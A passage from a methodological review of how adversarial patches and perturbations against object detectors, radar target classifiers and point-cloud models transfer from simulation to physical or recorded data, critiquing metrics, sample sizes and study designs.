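and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over object classes. The measure needs a label for every object in the scene, and it includes objects that the attacker never targeted. It also falls if a patch causes false detections, even when the patch hides nothing.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports average precision for its digital tests, treating the detector's own output on the clean images as correct. The clean score is therefore 100 by definition, and objects the detector missed in the clean images don't count. For the physical tests, the researchers showed patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures and averaged the highest detection score from each frame. Using a screen kept the patch's position and size the same for every pattern. Average precision and detection scores are different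 quantities, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a transfer gap.

The cardboard tests had two controls, a black screen and a patch of random noise. The black screen shows how well the detector works when part of the figure is covered, while the random noise also shows the effect of a busy pattern. The effect of a random patch depends on the target. In the digital tests on people, a random patch lowered average precision only from 100 to 92, while an earlier optimised patch lowered it to 25. In the aerial study, a random patch on a car's roof lowered mAP from 56 to 20, and the optimised patch lowered it to 6, so covering the roof with a random patch accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. The same random and optimised patches reduced objectness scores by 29% and 73%, which suggests instead that optimisation caused most of the effect. The study concludes that its optimised patterns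 caused most of the loss in accuracy, but its mAP figures for the roof patch don't support this. Its outdoor measure also compares patched cars with uncovered ones, so it counts the effect of covering the roof as part of the attack.

### Ranking many attacks

Researchers who use a simulator to decide which patches to print mainly need it to rank the patches correctly. Robotics laboratories similarly compare control programs, called policies, in simulation before running the best ones on a robot. They have developed scores for how well the simulation predicts the real results, and the same formulas work for attacks.

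Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the simulated and real success rates of attack $i$ out of $n$. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}} .$$

If three attacks succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation but 30%, 20% and 10% of the time on real data, the correlation is 1 even though the simulator overstates each rate by 60 percentage points. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated tests for surgical robots, therefore also reports the mean bias error, which is the average of $x_i-y_i$. This average reveals a constant offset, but errors in opposite directions cancel out.

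*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced a set of simulated robot tests called SIMPLER, raises a different objection to Pearson correlation. A simulator can be useful without a straight-line relationship, as long as policies that do better in reality also do better in simulation. The Spearman correlation looks only at this order. If $d_i$ is the difference between an attack's rank in simulation and its rank in reality, and there are no ties, then

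$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Spearman correlation ignores how much a wrong order costs. The SIMPLER paper proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to take this into account. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used it to check whether a video-generating model could rank eight versions of a robot policy, and writes it as

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j} V_{ij} ,$$

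where $V_{ij}$ is the real difference $|y_i-y_j|$ if the simulation puts $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. Lower values are better. Suppose attacks A, B and C have simulated success rates of 90%, 80% and 40%. If their real rates are 50%, 55% and 10%, the simulator has swapped A and B, but choosing A costs only 5 points. If the real rates are 20%, 55% and 10%, the same mistake costs 35 points. Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases, while MMRV rises from 0.03 to 0.23.

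All of these scores are unstable when there are few items to rank. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot policies in three simulators and on a real robot. The average Spearman correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 across the simulators. For one simulator, the correlation was 0 when the researchers changed the scene's appearance and 1 when they reworded the instructions. A random ordering of five policies would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so a single value at that level is weak evidence. The real ranking is also uncertain, because each policy had only five real attempts at each task under each kind of change.

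*H2RBench* (2026) has only four methods per task, so it pools all 16 combinations of method and task rather than calculating a correlation within each task. But pooling can itself create a correlation. If some tasks are easy in both settings and others are hard in both, the pooled correlation will be high even if the simulator ranks the methods at random within each task. The benchmark also reports MMRV within tasks, where differences in difficulty between tasks can't have this effect.

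Comparing a simulator with another substitute for human-run tests is also useful. *AutoEval* (2025) compared the simulator SIMPLER with a system that automatically runs tests on real robots. SIMPLER's results matched those of human-run tests less closely than the automatic system's did.

A simulator can also rank policies correctly but get their weaknesses wrong. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* measures this with a sensitivity score for each type of change $d$:

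$$I_d = \frac{\max_{d'} S_{d'} - S_d}{\max_{d'} S_{d'} - \min_{d'} S_{d'}} ,$$

where $S_d$ is a policy's success rate under that change. The most damaging change scores 1 and the least damaging scores 0. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most damage, with an average score of 1.00, followed by a changed layout at 0.68. One simulator had them the other way round, at 0.30 and 1.00. For a patch, researchers could compare the effects of distance, angle and lighting in the same way. The scaling hides the size of the effects, however, so a patch whose success rate varies by 2 points between conditions can have the same profile as one that varies by 60.

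### Small samples and video frames

Physical tests often have so few trials that chance alone could explain a large gap. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show the uncertainty in a success rate. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ independent trials, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} , \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

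The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 70% to 97% for 18 successes in 20 trials, and from 38% to 96% for 4 successes in 5. Most of the sticker attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on production cars never worked, but three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 56%.

Gains are harder to estimate precisely than rates, because the control rate is also uncertain. In the invented example, the physical gain was 15 points (60% minus 45%). With 20 attack trials and 20 control trials, the 95% interval extends about 31 points in either direction, so it includes zero. Excluding zero would take roughly 85 trials of each kind. A transfer gap between two gains depends on four uncertain rates, so it needs even more trials.

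Video seems to solve the problem, because a short recording contains hundreds of frames. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same view in the same light, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If $N$ frames come from drives of $m$ frames each, and $w$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same drive, the number of independent frames that would carry as much information is about

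$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\,w} .$$

With $w = 0.5$, 600 frames from 6 drives are equivalent to $600/(1+99\times0.5)$, or about 12, independent frames. At an observed success rate of 90%, treating all 600 frames as independent gives an interval of 87% to 92%, while using 12 gives roughly 62% to 98%. Filming at a higher frame rate hardly helps, because six drives with this correlation can never provide the equivalent of more than 12 independent frames. Recording 10 frames in each of 60 drives would also give 600 frames, but they would be equivalent to about 109 independent ones.

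The aerial study collected 5,225 frames at its street site at 25 frames per second, which is about three and a half minutes of video if the researchers kept every frame. Only three cars appear in its physical tests. Still photographs can be dependent too. *AdvScene* used about 305 photographs of each of seven objects, which provide much more evidence about those objects than about any others. The simplest remedy is to calculate one result per drive or object and base the interval on those results.

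### What the design allows a number to mean

Even a precise difference between two success rates can have several causes. The following choices decide which of them it includes.

| Design choice | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Matched pairs | The effect of replacing simulated data with sensor data for the same view |
| Unmatched conditions | That effect, plus differences in distance, lighting and background |
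| Same attack in both settings | Whether a particular pattern survives |
| Attack recomputed for each setting | Whether the method works in both |
| Same victim model | The effect of the data on one model |
| Different or retrained victim | The effects of data and model together |
| All attacks tested physically | How often the method works in each setting |
| Only digital successes tested physically | How often a digital success survives |

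*AdvScene* nearly isolates the effect of using rendered rather than real images, because it tests the same classifier on photographs and renderings of the same patch from the same camera positions. The aerial study's digital and outdoor tests used the same street site, but the digital frames aren't paired with the outdoor ones.

The 28-point difference on the model car is harder to interpret. Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulated and physical cars and computed each network's perturbation from its own training images, so the results being compared differ in both network and perturbation. The experiment also doesn't test whether a pattern survives being printed or captured through a lens, because software added the perturbation after the camera had recorded the image. They suggest that noise and variability make real images harder to attack, which is plausible, but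 the design can't separate that effect from the other differences.

Adapting the victim model to the simulator can also change the result. In the comparison of robot policies, a small amount of extra training on data from the best of the three simulators raised that simulator's average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.88.

Selecting attacks that succeed digitally can raise or lower the physical success rate. Kurakin and colleagues tested both randomly chosen pictures and pictures for which the digital attack had worked with high confidence. Selection raised the share of attacked photographs that the classifier got wrong from 64% to 95% for the one-step attack, but lowered it from 51% to 40% for an attack that takes many small steps. The researchers suggest that the many-step attack often achieves high confidence through fine details that photography destroys.

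Selection can also happen when researchers decide what to publish. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* reports digital results for its patches against eight detectors, seven of which were not used to design them. The researchers also ran physical tests against detectors not used in the design, but left out those results because they were "not good enough to be reported". Estimates of physical transfer based only on the published figures will therefore be too high.

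## Attacks computed on synthetic data and tested on recorded sensor data

Researchers can test whether an attack transfers from simulated data to sensor data entirely in software. They compute the perturbation or patch on simulated images, add it digitally to recorded ones, and run the victim model on the result. Because the pattern is never printed or photographed, any loss of success comes from differences between the two kinds of image, or between the models trained on them. The best evidence comes from radar, which has a public dataset of matched simulated and recorded images.

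### Radar images and the SAMPLE dataset

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. It sends out radio pulses, and software combines the echoes from the whole flight path into an image as sharp as one very long antenna would produce. "Synthetic" refers to this imaginary antenna, so a SAR image can be recorded rather than simulated. Bright pixels mark places that reflect the pulses strongly back to the radar, such as the corners and edges of a vehicle.

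Recording these images means flying a radar, which is expensive. The standard public collection of military vehicle images, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes simulated counterparts to some of the MSTAR images, made to supplement the collection. The researchers calculated how radar pulses would bounce off computer models of the vehicles. A hatch in the wrong position changes the echo, so they used photographs from the original recordings to set doors, hatches and small equipment correctly, down to about the radar's wavelength of 3 cm. They also copied the original viewing settings, pixel spacing and image-forming algorithm.

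The simulated images still differ from the measured ones ("measured" is radar researchers' term for sensor data). The simulated ground is flat and empty, while the real ground has slopes, rocks and plants. The simulated vehicles have no dents or dirt, and the echoes are only approximated because an exact calculation would take too long. A person comparing the two images of a pair sees similar vehicles against different backgrounds. The differences matter more to a neural network, which does far worse on measured images if it was trained only on simulated ones.

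### What an attacker loses without measured data

Most studies of attacks on radar classifiers have used only measured data. In *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, for example, the surrogate and all seven victim models were trained on MSTAR. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, object that a real attacker would rarely have the victim's data, because its owners guard it closely. But an attacker who wants to disguise their own vehicles knows what those vehicles look like and can simulate them. The attacker can work out the radar's frequency and viewing angle from intelligence and intercepted signals.

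To test this kind of attacker, they used 1,345 SAMPLE pairs showing ten types of vehicle. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on the simulated images as the surrogate, and eleven victim models of various designs on the measured images. For each pair, they computed a perturbation from the simulated image, added it to the measured one, and counted a success when a victim misclassified the result. No pixel could change by more than 16/255 of the brightness range. For comparison, they gave the attacker a ResNet-18 trained on the measured images. The table shows averages over the victims for six published attacks.

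| Attack | Attacker has measured data | Attacker has only simulated data | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD: many small gradient steps | 51.9% | 25.0% | 48% |
| TI: gradient steps that tolerate small shifts of the image | 78.7% | 42.5% | 54% |
| CDA: a second network generates the perturbation | 79.5% | 39.5% | 50% |
| BIA: another generating network | 79.0% | 41.1% | 52% |
| DF-UA: one perturbation for all images | 47.5% | 28.2% | 59% |
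| CS-UA: another single perturbation | 48.0% | 25.7% | 54% |

The best average success rate was about 80% with measured data and a little over 40% without it. Depending on the attack, the success rate fell by 19 to 40 percentage points without measured data, which was always close to half its value. Errors unrelated to the attacks hardly affect these figures, since every victim model classified at least 99.7% of the images correctly without an attack, and random noise within the same limit caused errors in less than 0.2% of cases on average.

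The attacker without measured data uses a different surrogate and also computes the perturbation from a different image. The last two attacks in the table hint at which difference matters more. They use the same perturbation on every image, so a poor match within one pair should affect them little. Yet they lost nearly as much as the others, which suggests that imperfect pairing isn't the main problem. This is only a hint, because the attacker still optimised the single perturbation on simulated images.

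The 80% figure also reflects an unusual advantage for the attacker. Peng and colleagues had so few images that they used all of them for training, so this attacker's surrogate was trained on exactly the same images as the victim models. The attacks were also tested on those images. With new measured images, the results in both columns could differ.

Success rates varied widely between victims. With PGD, the surrogate trained on simulated data did much worse than the one trained on measured data against seven older or smaller networks, but slightly better against two of the newer designs, Swin Transformer (30% versus 29%) and ConvNeXt (44% versus 42%). The surrogate's architecture also mattered. A ConvNeXt surrogate trained on simulated images averaged 39%, compared with 25% for ResNet-18 and 18% for the larger ResNet-34. Part of its advantage came from success rates above 80% against the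 Swin and ConvNeXt victims, so an attacker who guesses the victim's design can make up for some of the lack of measured data.

### Estimating transfer with noisy copies

An attacker without the victim or its data can't measure how well an attack will transfer. Peng and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute that the attacker can compute. Their starting point is that the surrogate's gradient has to agree with the victim's, as in the earlier derivation based on matching signs, although they measure agreement with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Let $g_f(x)$ be the gradient of model $f$'s loss at image $x$, and let $x^{\text{syn}}$ and $x^{\text{mea}}$ be the simulated and measured images of a pair. The attacker would like to maximise

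$$\cos\big(g_{\text{sur}}(x^{\text{syn}}),\; g_{\text{vic}}(x^{\text{mea}})\big),$$

but the second gradient is unknown. They replace this goal with two others. Let $f$ be the original surrogate, $f^{*}$ a modified version of it, and $n$ random noise added separately to each pixel. Then

$$A_{\text{data}} = \cos\big(g_{f^*}(x^{\text{syn}}+n),\; g_{f^*}(x^{\text{syn}})\big), \qquad A_{\text{model}} = \cos\big(g_{f^*}(x^{\text{syn}}),\; g_f(x^{\text{syn}})\big),$$

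and the estimate of transferability is their average, $T=\tfrac12(A_{\text{data}}+A_{\text{model}})$.

A noisy copy of the simulated image can stand in for a measured one because it only has to show whether the gradient keeps its direction when the image changes and the vehicle stays the same. Random noise has none of the slopes, plants or dents that the simulation leaves out, but the measured image is also an altered view of that vehicle. A gradient that keeps its direction under heavy noise is therefore more likely to keep it on measured data. For ResNet-18, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about three times the largest change the attack was allowed to make.

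A model could also get steady gradients by losing most of what it had learned about vehicles. $A_{\text{model}}$ discourages this by keeping the new gradients close to the original surrogate's gradients, which were already weakly aligned with the victims' gradients on most pairs.

Peng and colleagues improve the surrogate in two stages. They first continue training it, rewarding a high $A_{\text{data}}$ as well as correct classification. They then freeze its weights and maximize $T$ by adjusting how smoothly the network's units respond and how strongly its main layers count relative to the shortcuts around them. To check the estimate, they tried a hundred random combinations of these two settings on ResNet-18 and compared $T$ with the actual average success rate. The Pearson correlation was 0.85 for the original surrogate and 0.94 after the extra training. Using $A_{\text{data}}$ alone, the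 correlations were 0.62 and 0.77. All the variants shared one basic design and one simulated dataset, so the test doesn't show that $T$ can be used to choose between different networks or simulators.

With the PGD attack, the improved ResNet-18 raised the average success rate from 25.0% to 47.4%. The unimproved surrogate trained on measured data reached 51.9%, so this closes 83% of the gap. But PGD was one of the weaker attacks in the comparison, and the method closed much less of the gap for the stronger ones:

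| Attack | Simulated data only | With improved surrogate | Measured data | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 25.0% | 47.4% | 51.9% | 83% |
| TI | 42.5% | 56.2% | 78.7% | 38% |
| CDA | 39.5% | 49.3% | 79.5% | 24% |

Even the PGD result depends on averaging over victims. The improved surrogate beat the one trained on measured data against Swin Transformer (64% to 29%) and ConvNeXt (68% to 42%), but did worse against six of the other eight victims that allow a comparison. Against the small network ShuffleNet, it reached 30%, compared with 53% for the surrogate trained on measured data. The result also varies with chance in the training. The average over five repeats was 45.2%, a little below the headline figure, and Peng and colleagues warn users of their code to expect small differences.

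Surprisingly, training ResNet-18 on noisy simulated images raised its accuracy on measured images from 66% to 91% but weakened the attacks computed on it from 25% to 18%. The surrogate from the full two-stage method recognised only 47% of the measured images, yet it produced the strongest attacks. A laboratory therefore can't judge whether a surrogate is suitable for attack tests by its accuracy on sensor data. The result also supports the explanation that noisy copies help attacks transfer by steadying the gradients, since using noise as ordinary training data made transfer worse.

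A group at Northwestern Polytechnical University has since studied the same setting. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems' Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025) also estimates transferability and then modifies the surrogate, but adds a stage that trains the surrogate on generated, evenly distributed substitute data. The group reports better transfer than earlier methods across several attacks. This supports the general approach, but it is weaker evidence than a repeat of the original comparison on new measured data would be.

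### Imperfect matches and real echoes

SAMPLE gives the attacker a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle, often with the same hatches open. A real attacker would have less closely matched images. When Peng and colleagues loosened the match by adding speckle (the grainy noise typical of radar) or blur to the simulated training images, the attacks worked about as well as before or slightly better. The researchers suggest that the shape of the vehicle matters more than the fine quality of the simulation.

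When Peng and colleagues trained the surrogate and the victims on separate random selections of 70% of the images, attacks transferred less well, although the improved surrogates kept their advantage. This is still a mild version of an unpaired test, because both selections came from the same ten vehicle types and the same range of angles. The researchers leave differences in viewing geometry, imaging algorithm and type of object to later work. Transfer might fall much further if an attacker had the wrong model of tank or misjudged the radar's angle.

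All these perturbations exist only in image files. To produce one in a real radar image, an attacker would have to change the echoes, either with jamming equipment or by placing reflecting objects on or near the vehicle. Peng and colleagues imitated the second option by restricting the attack to three artificial point reflectors. On 100 images, the average success rate against four victim models was 26% with the plain surrogate and 35% with the improved one. This attack is closer to something a person could build, but software drew the reflectors into the finished image. The experiment did not test whether real reflectors would produce the intended echoes, or keep producing them as the aircraft moved.

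### Patches from a game engine

Zarei, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Fake it till you break it*, took a similar approach with adversarial patches for ordinary cameras. They generated images of pedestrians and vehicles with a tool built on the Unreal game engine, trained object detectors on them, and optimised patches against those detectors. They then applied the patches to real images and tested them on detectors trained on three real datasets, COCO, VIRAT (surveillance video) and VisDrone (recorded from drones).

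According to the abstract, patches made this way greatly enlarge the range of possible attacks on vision models, but it gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how much less effective the patches were on real images. The design would also make such a loss hard to explain, because the simulated and real scenes aren't matched pairs and the three real datasets differ in viewpoint and object size. A patch that works on MSCOCO and fails on VisDrone, for example, might have failed because people look different from above. Two controls would help narrow down the cause: a patch optimised on a detector trained on the real dataset, and a random patch of the same size.

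A patch is easier to test this way than the radar perturbations because its designer optimises it to work across many scenes, so it doesn't need a simulated counterpart of each real image. It is also easier to turn into a physical object, but a patch that works digitally can lose much of its effect when printed. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* found printed patches far harder to use successfully in a desert filmed from above than in the easier conditions of earlier tests.

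### Computer-made shapes and scanned objects

A point cloud describes an object as a set of points on its surface, usually recorded by a depth camera or lidar. Studies of attacks on point clouds often report results on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. *APC* (2026) describes ModelNet40 as a set of complete, noise-free shapes from design software, and ScanObjectNN as scans of real objects, with noise and many missing points. This comparison is less direct than the radar one because attacks computed on one dataset are not tested on the other. Researchers train separate models and compute new attacks for each dataset, so the results only show whether a method works on both kinds of data.

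Several studies report that attacks work better on scans than on synthetic shapes. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) found that every attack it tested transferred noticeably better between models on scans. It attributes this to noise and missing points, which already make the attacked models less certain, so a weaker perturbation is enough to change their output.

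*Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) draws the same conclusion for all the attacks it tested, but its results are more mixed. The table shows how often the paper's own attack, computed on a PointNet surrogate, succeeded under two limits on how far the points may move.

| Victim | Shapes, limit 0.18 | Scans, limit 0.18 | Shapes, limit 0.45 | Scans, limit 0.45 |
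|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ (SSG) | 80.6% | 68.0% | 88.0% | 70.3% |
| PT | 65.6% | 67.0% | 84.7% | 68.9% |
| PCT | 30.4% | 63.6% | 48.6% | 66.8% |
| Point-PN | 42.5% | 80.0% | 61.5% | 81.8% |
| Average of all nine victims | 51.2% | 64.5% | 65.4% | 66.6% |

Under the tighter limit, scans were easier to attack than clean shapes by 13 points on average, although they were harder to attack for three of the nine victim models. Under the looser limit, the difference almost disappeared, because loosening the limit helped the attack a great deal on clean shapes and very little on scans. A comparison at only one limit could therefore suggest either that scans are easier to attack or that there is almost no difference.

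Some of the higher success on scans may be errors that the victim models would have made anyway, because the paper counts misclassified objects without subtracting a clean error rate. An older attack in the same tests, 3D-Adv, hardly transfers, so its success rate can serve as a rough estimate of that error rate. On clean shapes, 3D-Adv succeeded in 0% of cases against PCT and 1.2% against Point-PN. On scans, it succeeded in 8.6% and 27.3%. Subtracting these rates from the newer attack's success rates leaves about 30 percentage points on shapes and 55 on scans against PCT, and 41 and 53 against Point-PN. More frequent mistakes on scans therefore explain much of the difference for Point-PN but only a small part of it for PCT, which is probably easier to push into an error on scans.

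Whether an attack succeeds more often on shapes or on scans can also depend on the design of the network being attacked. In *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026), an established attack computed on the network PCT succeeded against PointNet in 19% of cases on shapes and 51% on scans. Against PointMamba, a newer type of network, the same attack succeeded in 69% of cases on shapes and 54% on scans.

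Researchers disagree about how to interpret results on scans. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) found that even people could not recognise some unaltered scans, and considered its results on scans less representative than those on computer-made shapes. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) takes its success on ScanObjectNN as evidence that the method is effective "in real-world settings". That test used scans of real objects, but software added the adversarial points after scanning. A physical attacker would have to make a scanner record those points, which lie within a few hundredths of the object's size from its surface.

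## Printed patches photographed in the laboratory and outdoors

Printing a pattern and photographing it exposes an attack to ink, paper, daylight and a lens, which software tests leave out. Researchers have run such tests since 2016, and within a year they disagreed about whether the results were relevant to a moving car.

### The dispute of 2017

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that a printed adversarial picture can still fool a classifier when photographed with a phone, although printing and photographing removed most of the effect of some of their attacks. The 2017 paper *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* objected that a car's camera sees a sign from many distances and angles, and that the model recognised a perturbed picture correctly in most of those views. The researchers suspected that a perturbation works only near one scale. If so, a car would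 misread a stop sign for a short stretch of the approach and then read it correctly.

Athalye and colleagues responded in the same year with expectation over transformation, which they used to make 3D-printed objects that fooled a classifier from many angles. Other groups tried to include the effects of the real printer and camera when designing attacks. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the work this takes in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. In one method, the attacker must photograph the clean printed sign from various angles and distances before computing the attack. Another uses a network that imitates printing and photography, which the attacker must train by printing and photographing hundreds of images.

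Some physical attacks work at long range, as Cheng, Hu and colleagues showed with patches designed for that purpose, but other patches lose much of their effect within a few metres. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys and Van Ranst (2019) used a small printed board to hide people from a detector and reported that it worked well on film. Later papers use this pattern as a baseline and call it AdvPatch. In *AdvReal* (2025), a study of printed clothing, AdvPatch hid the wearer in 81% of photographs at 2 m but only 27% at 4 m. Its designers had optimised the patch against a different detector, but the study used the same detector at both distances, so the change of detector can't explain the drop.

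### A patch on the roof and a patch on the ground

A camera high above a car is a harder test, because the patch covers few pixels. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, by Woo and Lee, compares three placements. The first is a printed sheet on the roof, measuring 1.19 by 0.84 m. The second is a set of three strips on the ground, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, which enclose the car on three sides. The third uses only the two side strips. Du and colleagues point out that ground strips are practical because the owner can drive into the prepared space without modifying the car.

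Du and colleagues had already tested the roof sheet and the three strips in 2021, on the same kind of detector, a version of YOLOv3 retrained on overhead pictures of cars. In both studies the attacker had full access to the detector. The table shows how much each design reduced the objectness score when software pasted it into pictures of a side street.

| Pattern | Du and colleagues | Woo and Lee |
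|---|---|---|
| Optimised roof patch | 71% | 73% |
| Optimised strips around the car | 81% | 86% |
| Random pattern on the roof | 29% | 29% |
| Random strips around the car | 22% | 21% |

The two sets of digital results agree closely, and the strips win in both.

Woo and Lee's outdoor data appear to be the recordings from the 2021 paper rather than a new experiment. Woo and Lee describe 5,225 frames of the street, filmed from a building at a height of 40 m, and 2,126 frames of a car park, filmed from a drone at 60 m. The caption of their outdoor table cites the 2021 paper, and the two papers match on all eleven values, both frame totals, the printing paper and the frame rate. If the recordings are the same, nobody has filmed the patches that Woo and Lee optimised, and their study compares its own digital patches with another group's printed ones. The 2021 paper is the better source on how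 well a given patch transfers, because it reports digital and printed tests of the same patches.

The next table gives their outdoor results as objectness score ratios, so 0.25 means that a quarter of the original score remained.

| Car and site | Roof, parked in sun | Roof, parked in shade | Roof, moving | Strips, parked in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, street | 0.251 | 0.255 | 0.343 | 0.429 |
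| White, street | 0.285 | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.748 |
| Grey, car park | 0.509 | – | – | – |
| White, car park | 0.746 | – | – | – |
| Blue, car park | – | 0.208 | – | – |

All eleven values come from patches optimised with random changes in geometry and colour but without random weather. Du and colleagues did not print a weather-trained patch or a random pattern, so the only outdoor comparison is with the same cars without patches. The street baseline is 526 frames, about 21 seconds of video.

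Outdoors, the roof patch beat the strips by 18 points on the grey car and 46 on the white one, but this finding rests on just these two cars, parked in the sun on one street. Averaged over both cars, the roof patch reduced the score by 73%, about the same as in the digital test, while the strips reduced it by 41%, half their digital result. The digital and outdoor tests measure slightly different quantities, as explained earlier, but that is unlikely to explain why the strips lost half their effect outdoors and the roof patch lost none.

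Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which changes with viewpoint and small placement errors, whereas a sheet on the roof moves with the car. This is plausible, and a researcher could easily check it by shifting the strips a few centimetres in the digital images. The strips are also only a quarter as wide as the roof sheet, so blur would remove more of their detail. The roof patch seems to tolerate some distortion. Its length is 1.25 times its width in the digital version and 1.41 times in the printed sheet, so printing stretched the pattern by about 13% unless the researchers cropped it.

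The car park results are much weaker. In the digital test there, the roof patch removed 88% of the score and a random pattern removed 51%. Outdoors, the optimised patches removed 51% on average, ranging from 25% on the white car to 79% on the blue one. Without a printed random pattern for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the optimisation contributed anything at that site. The same is true of the strips around the white car in the street. They removed 25% of the score, while random strips had removed 22% in the digital test. The missing control matters less for the roof patch in the street, which removed 73% of the score. A random sheet would have to work more than twice as well in print as in software to produce that reduction.

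The patches were much less effective on the grey and white cars in the car park than on the street, but the extra 20 m of height may not be the reason. These cars stood in the sun at both sites, but the researchers filmed the street with a Canon camera from a balcony and the car park with a different camera on a drone, and they optimised a separate patch for each site. The strong result for the blue car doesn't show whether height mattered either, because it was the only car in the shade and had a lower score to begin with.

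Some of these reductions, such as the 25% on the white car, would probably leave the score above the detection threshold.

### Weather, smoothness and a measure that disagrees

Woo and Lee also conclude from their digital tests that random weather during optimisation does not help, and that the best placement differs between digital and outdoor tests. Both conclusions depend on using objectness as the measure. Their table also gives mean average precision, for which lower values mean a stronger attack. It was 56.2% for clean images.

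| Placement | Objectness reduction, without weather training | Objectness reduction, with weather training | mAP, without weather training | mAP, with weather training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.6% | 53.8% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Three strips | 85.5% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Two side strips | 67.4% | 66.5% | 10.9% | 5.5% |

In these figures, weather training weakens every patch by the first measure but strengthens it by the second, which is the disagreement mentioned earlier. The measures can disagree because average precision depends on whether real cars score higher than false detections, while the objectness reduction depends only on the cars' scores. A patch that halved every score would give an objectness reduction of 50% and leave the order of the detections unchanged. A patch that lowered the cars' scores by less but left false detections above them would reduce average precision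 more. Woo and Lee don't report which of these happened. They describe the two measures as consistent, which is true when patched images are compared with clean ones but not for the effect of weather training.

The reversal between the digital and outdoor tests is just as fragile. In the digital test, the roof patch already reduced average precision further than the three strips did, to 6.0% against 7.5%, so by that measure the order did not change outdoors. Subtracting the effect of a random pattern puts the strips ahead, because random roof patches did more damage than random strips. The optimised pattern then accounts for a loss of 14 points with the roof patch and 20 points with the strips.

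In the 2021 experiment, the patches without weather training did better by both average precision and objectness, and so did the strips. Two nearly identical tests have therefore produced opposite orders by average precision, with differences of 1 to 5 points. If each patch comes from a single optimisation run, chance could produce differences that small. Repeating the optimisation from several random starting patterns would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

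The weather simulation was also fairly crude. At each step, the software picked one of seven treatments at random, including fog, rain, snow, a shift to autumn colours and no change. The darkening treatment multiplied the brightness by a random number between 0 and 1, so some training images must have been nearly black. Woo and Lee think that such broad changes may give the optimiser inconsistent gradients. That would be a fault of this recipe rather than of weather training in general. The outdoor data can't help test this explanation, because they include no weather-trained patch and cover only sun and shade.

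The study's result on smoothness has a similar limit, because all the tests were digital. With no penalty on total variation, the three-strip patch reduced objectness by only 33%. A weight of 1.0 increased the reduction to 81%, and a weight of 40, which left an almost uniform colour, lowered it to 47%. Woo and Lee call moderate smoothness essential for physical patches, but their results show that fine patterns suffer from resizing even in digital tests. Each strip is drawn 400 pixels long, while the whole image that reaches the detector is only 256 pixels wide.

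### A screen in place of paper

Much of the difficulty with outdoor tests comes from conditions that change between one patch and the next. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* aims to remove these differences with the screen and cardboard figures described earlier. The tests used controlled laboratory lighting and six figures, at distances from 2 to 9 m, with the camera up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above or below.

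To test patches made of larger blocks of colour, they grouped each patch's pixels into clusters during the optimisation and gave each cluster one colour, so that the pattern had less fine detail to lose as the camera moved away. In digital tests, patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters hardly worked, and using more brought no further gain.

In the laboratory, the clustered patches usually lowered the detection score more than AdvPatch did, across most distances and angles. All the optimised patches tended to weaken with distance, but the detector's confidence in the cardboard figures also fell as the camera moved away when the screen was blank or showed random noise. At some distances the attack grew much stronger or weaker for no evident reason, and turning the camera away from the patch did not always weaken it. The researchers attributed this to losses in the imaging process and to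 lighting, although they had held the lighting fixed. The same kind of irregularity would be very hard to notice in an outdoor study.

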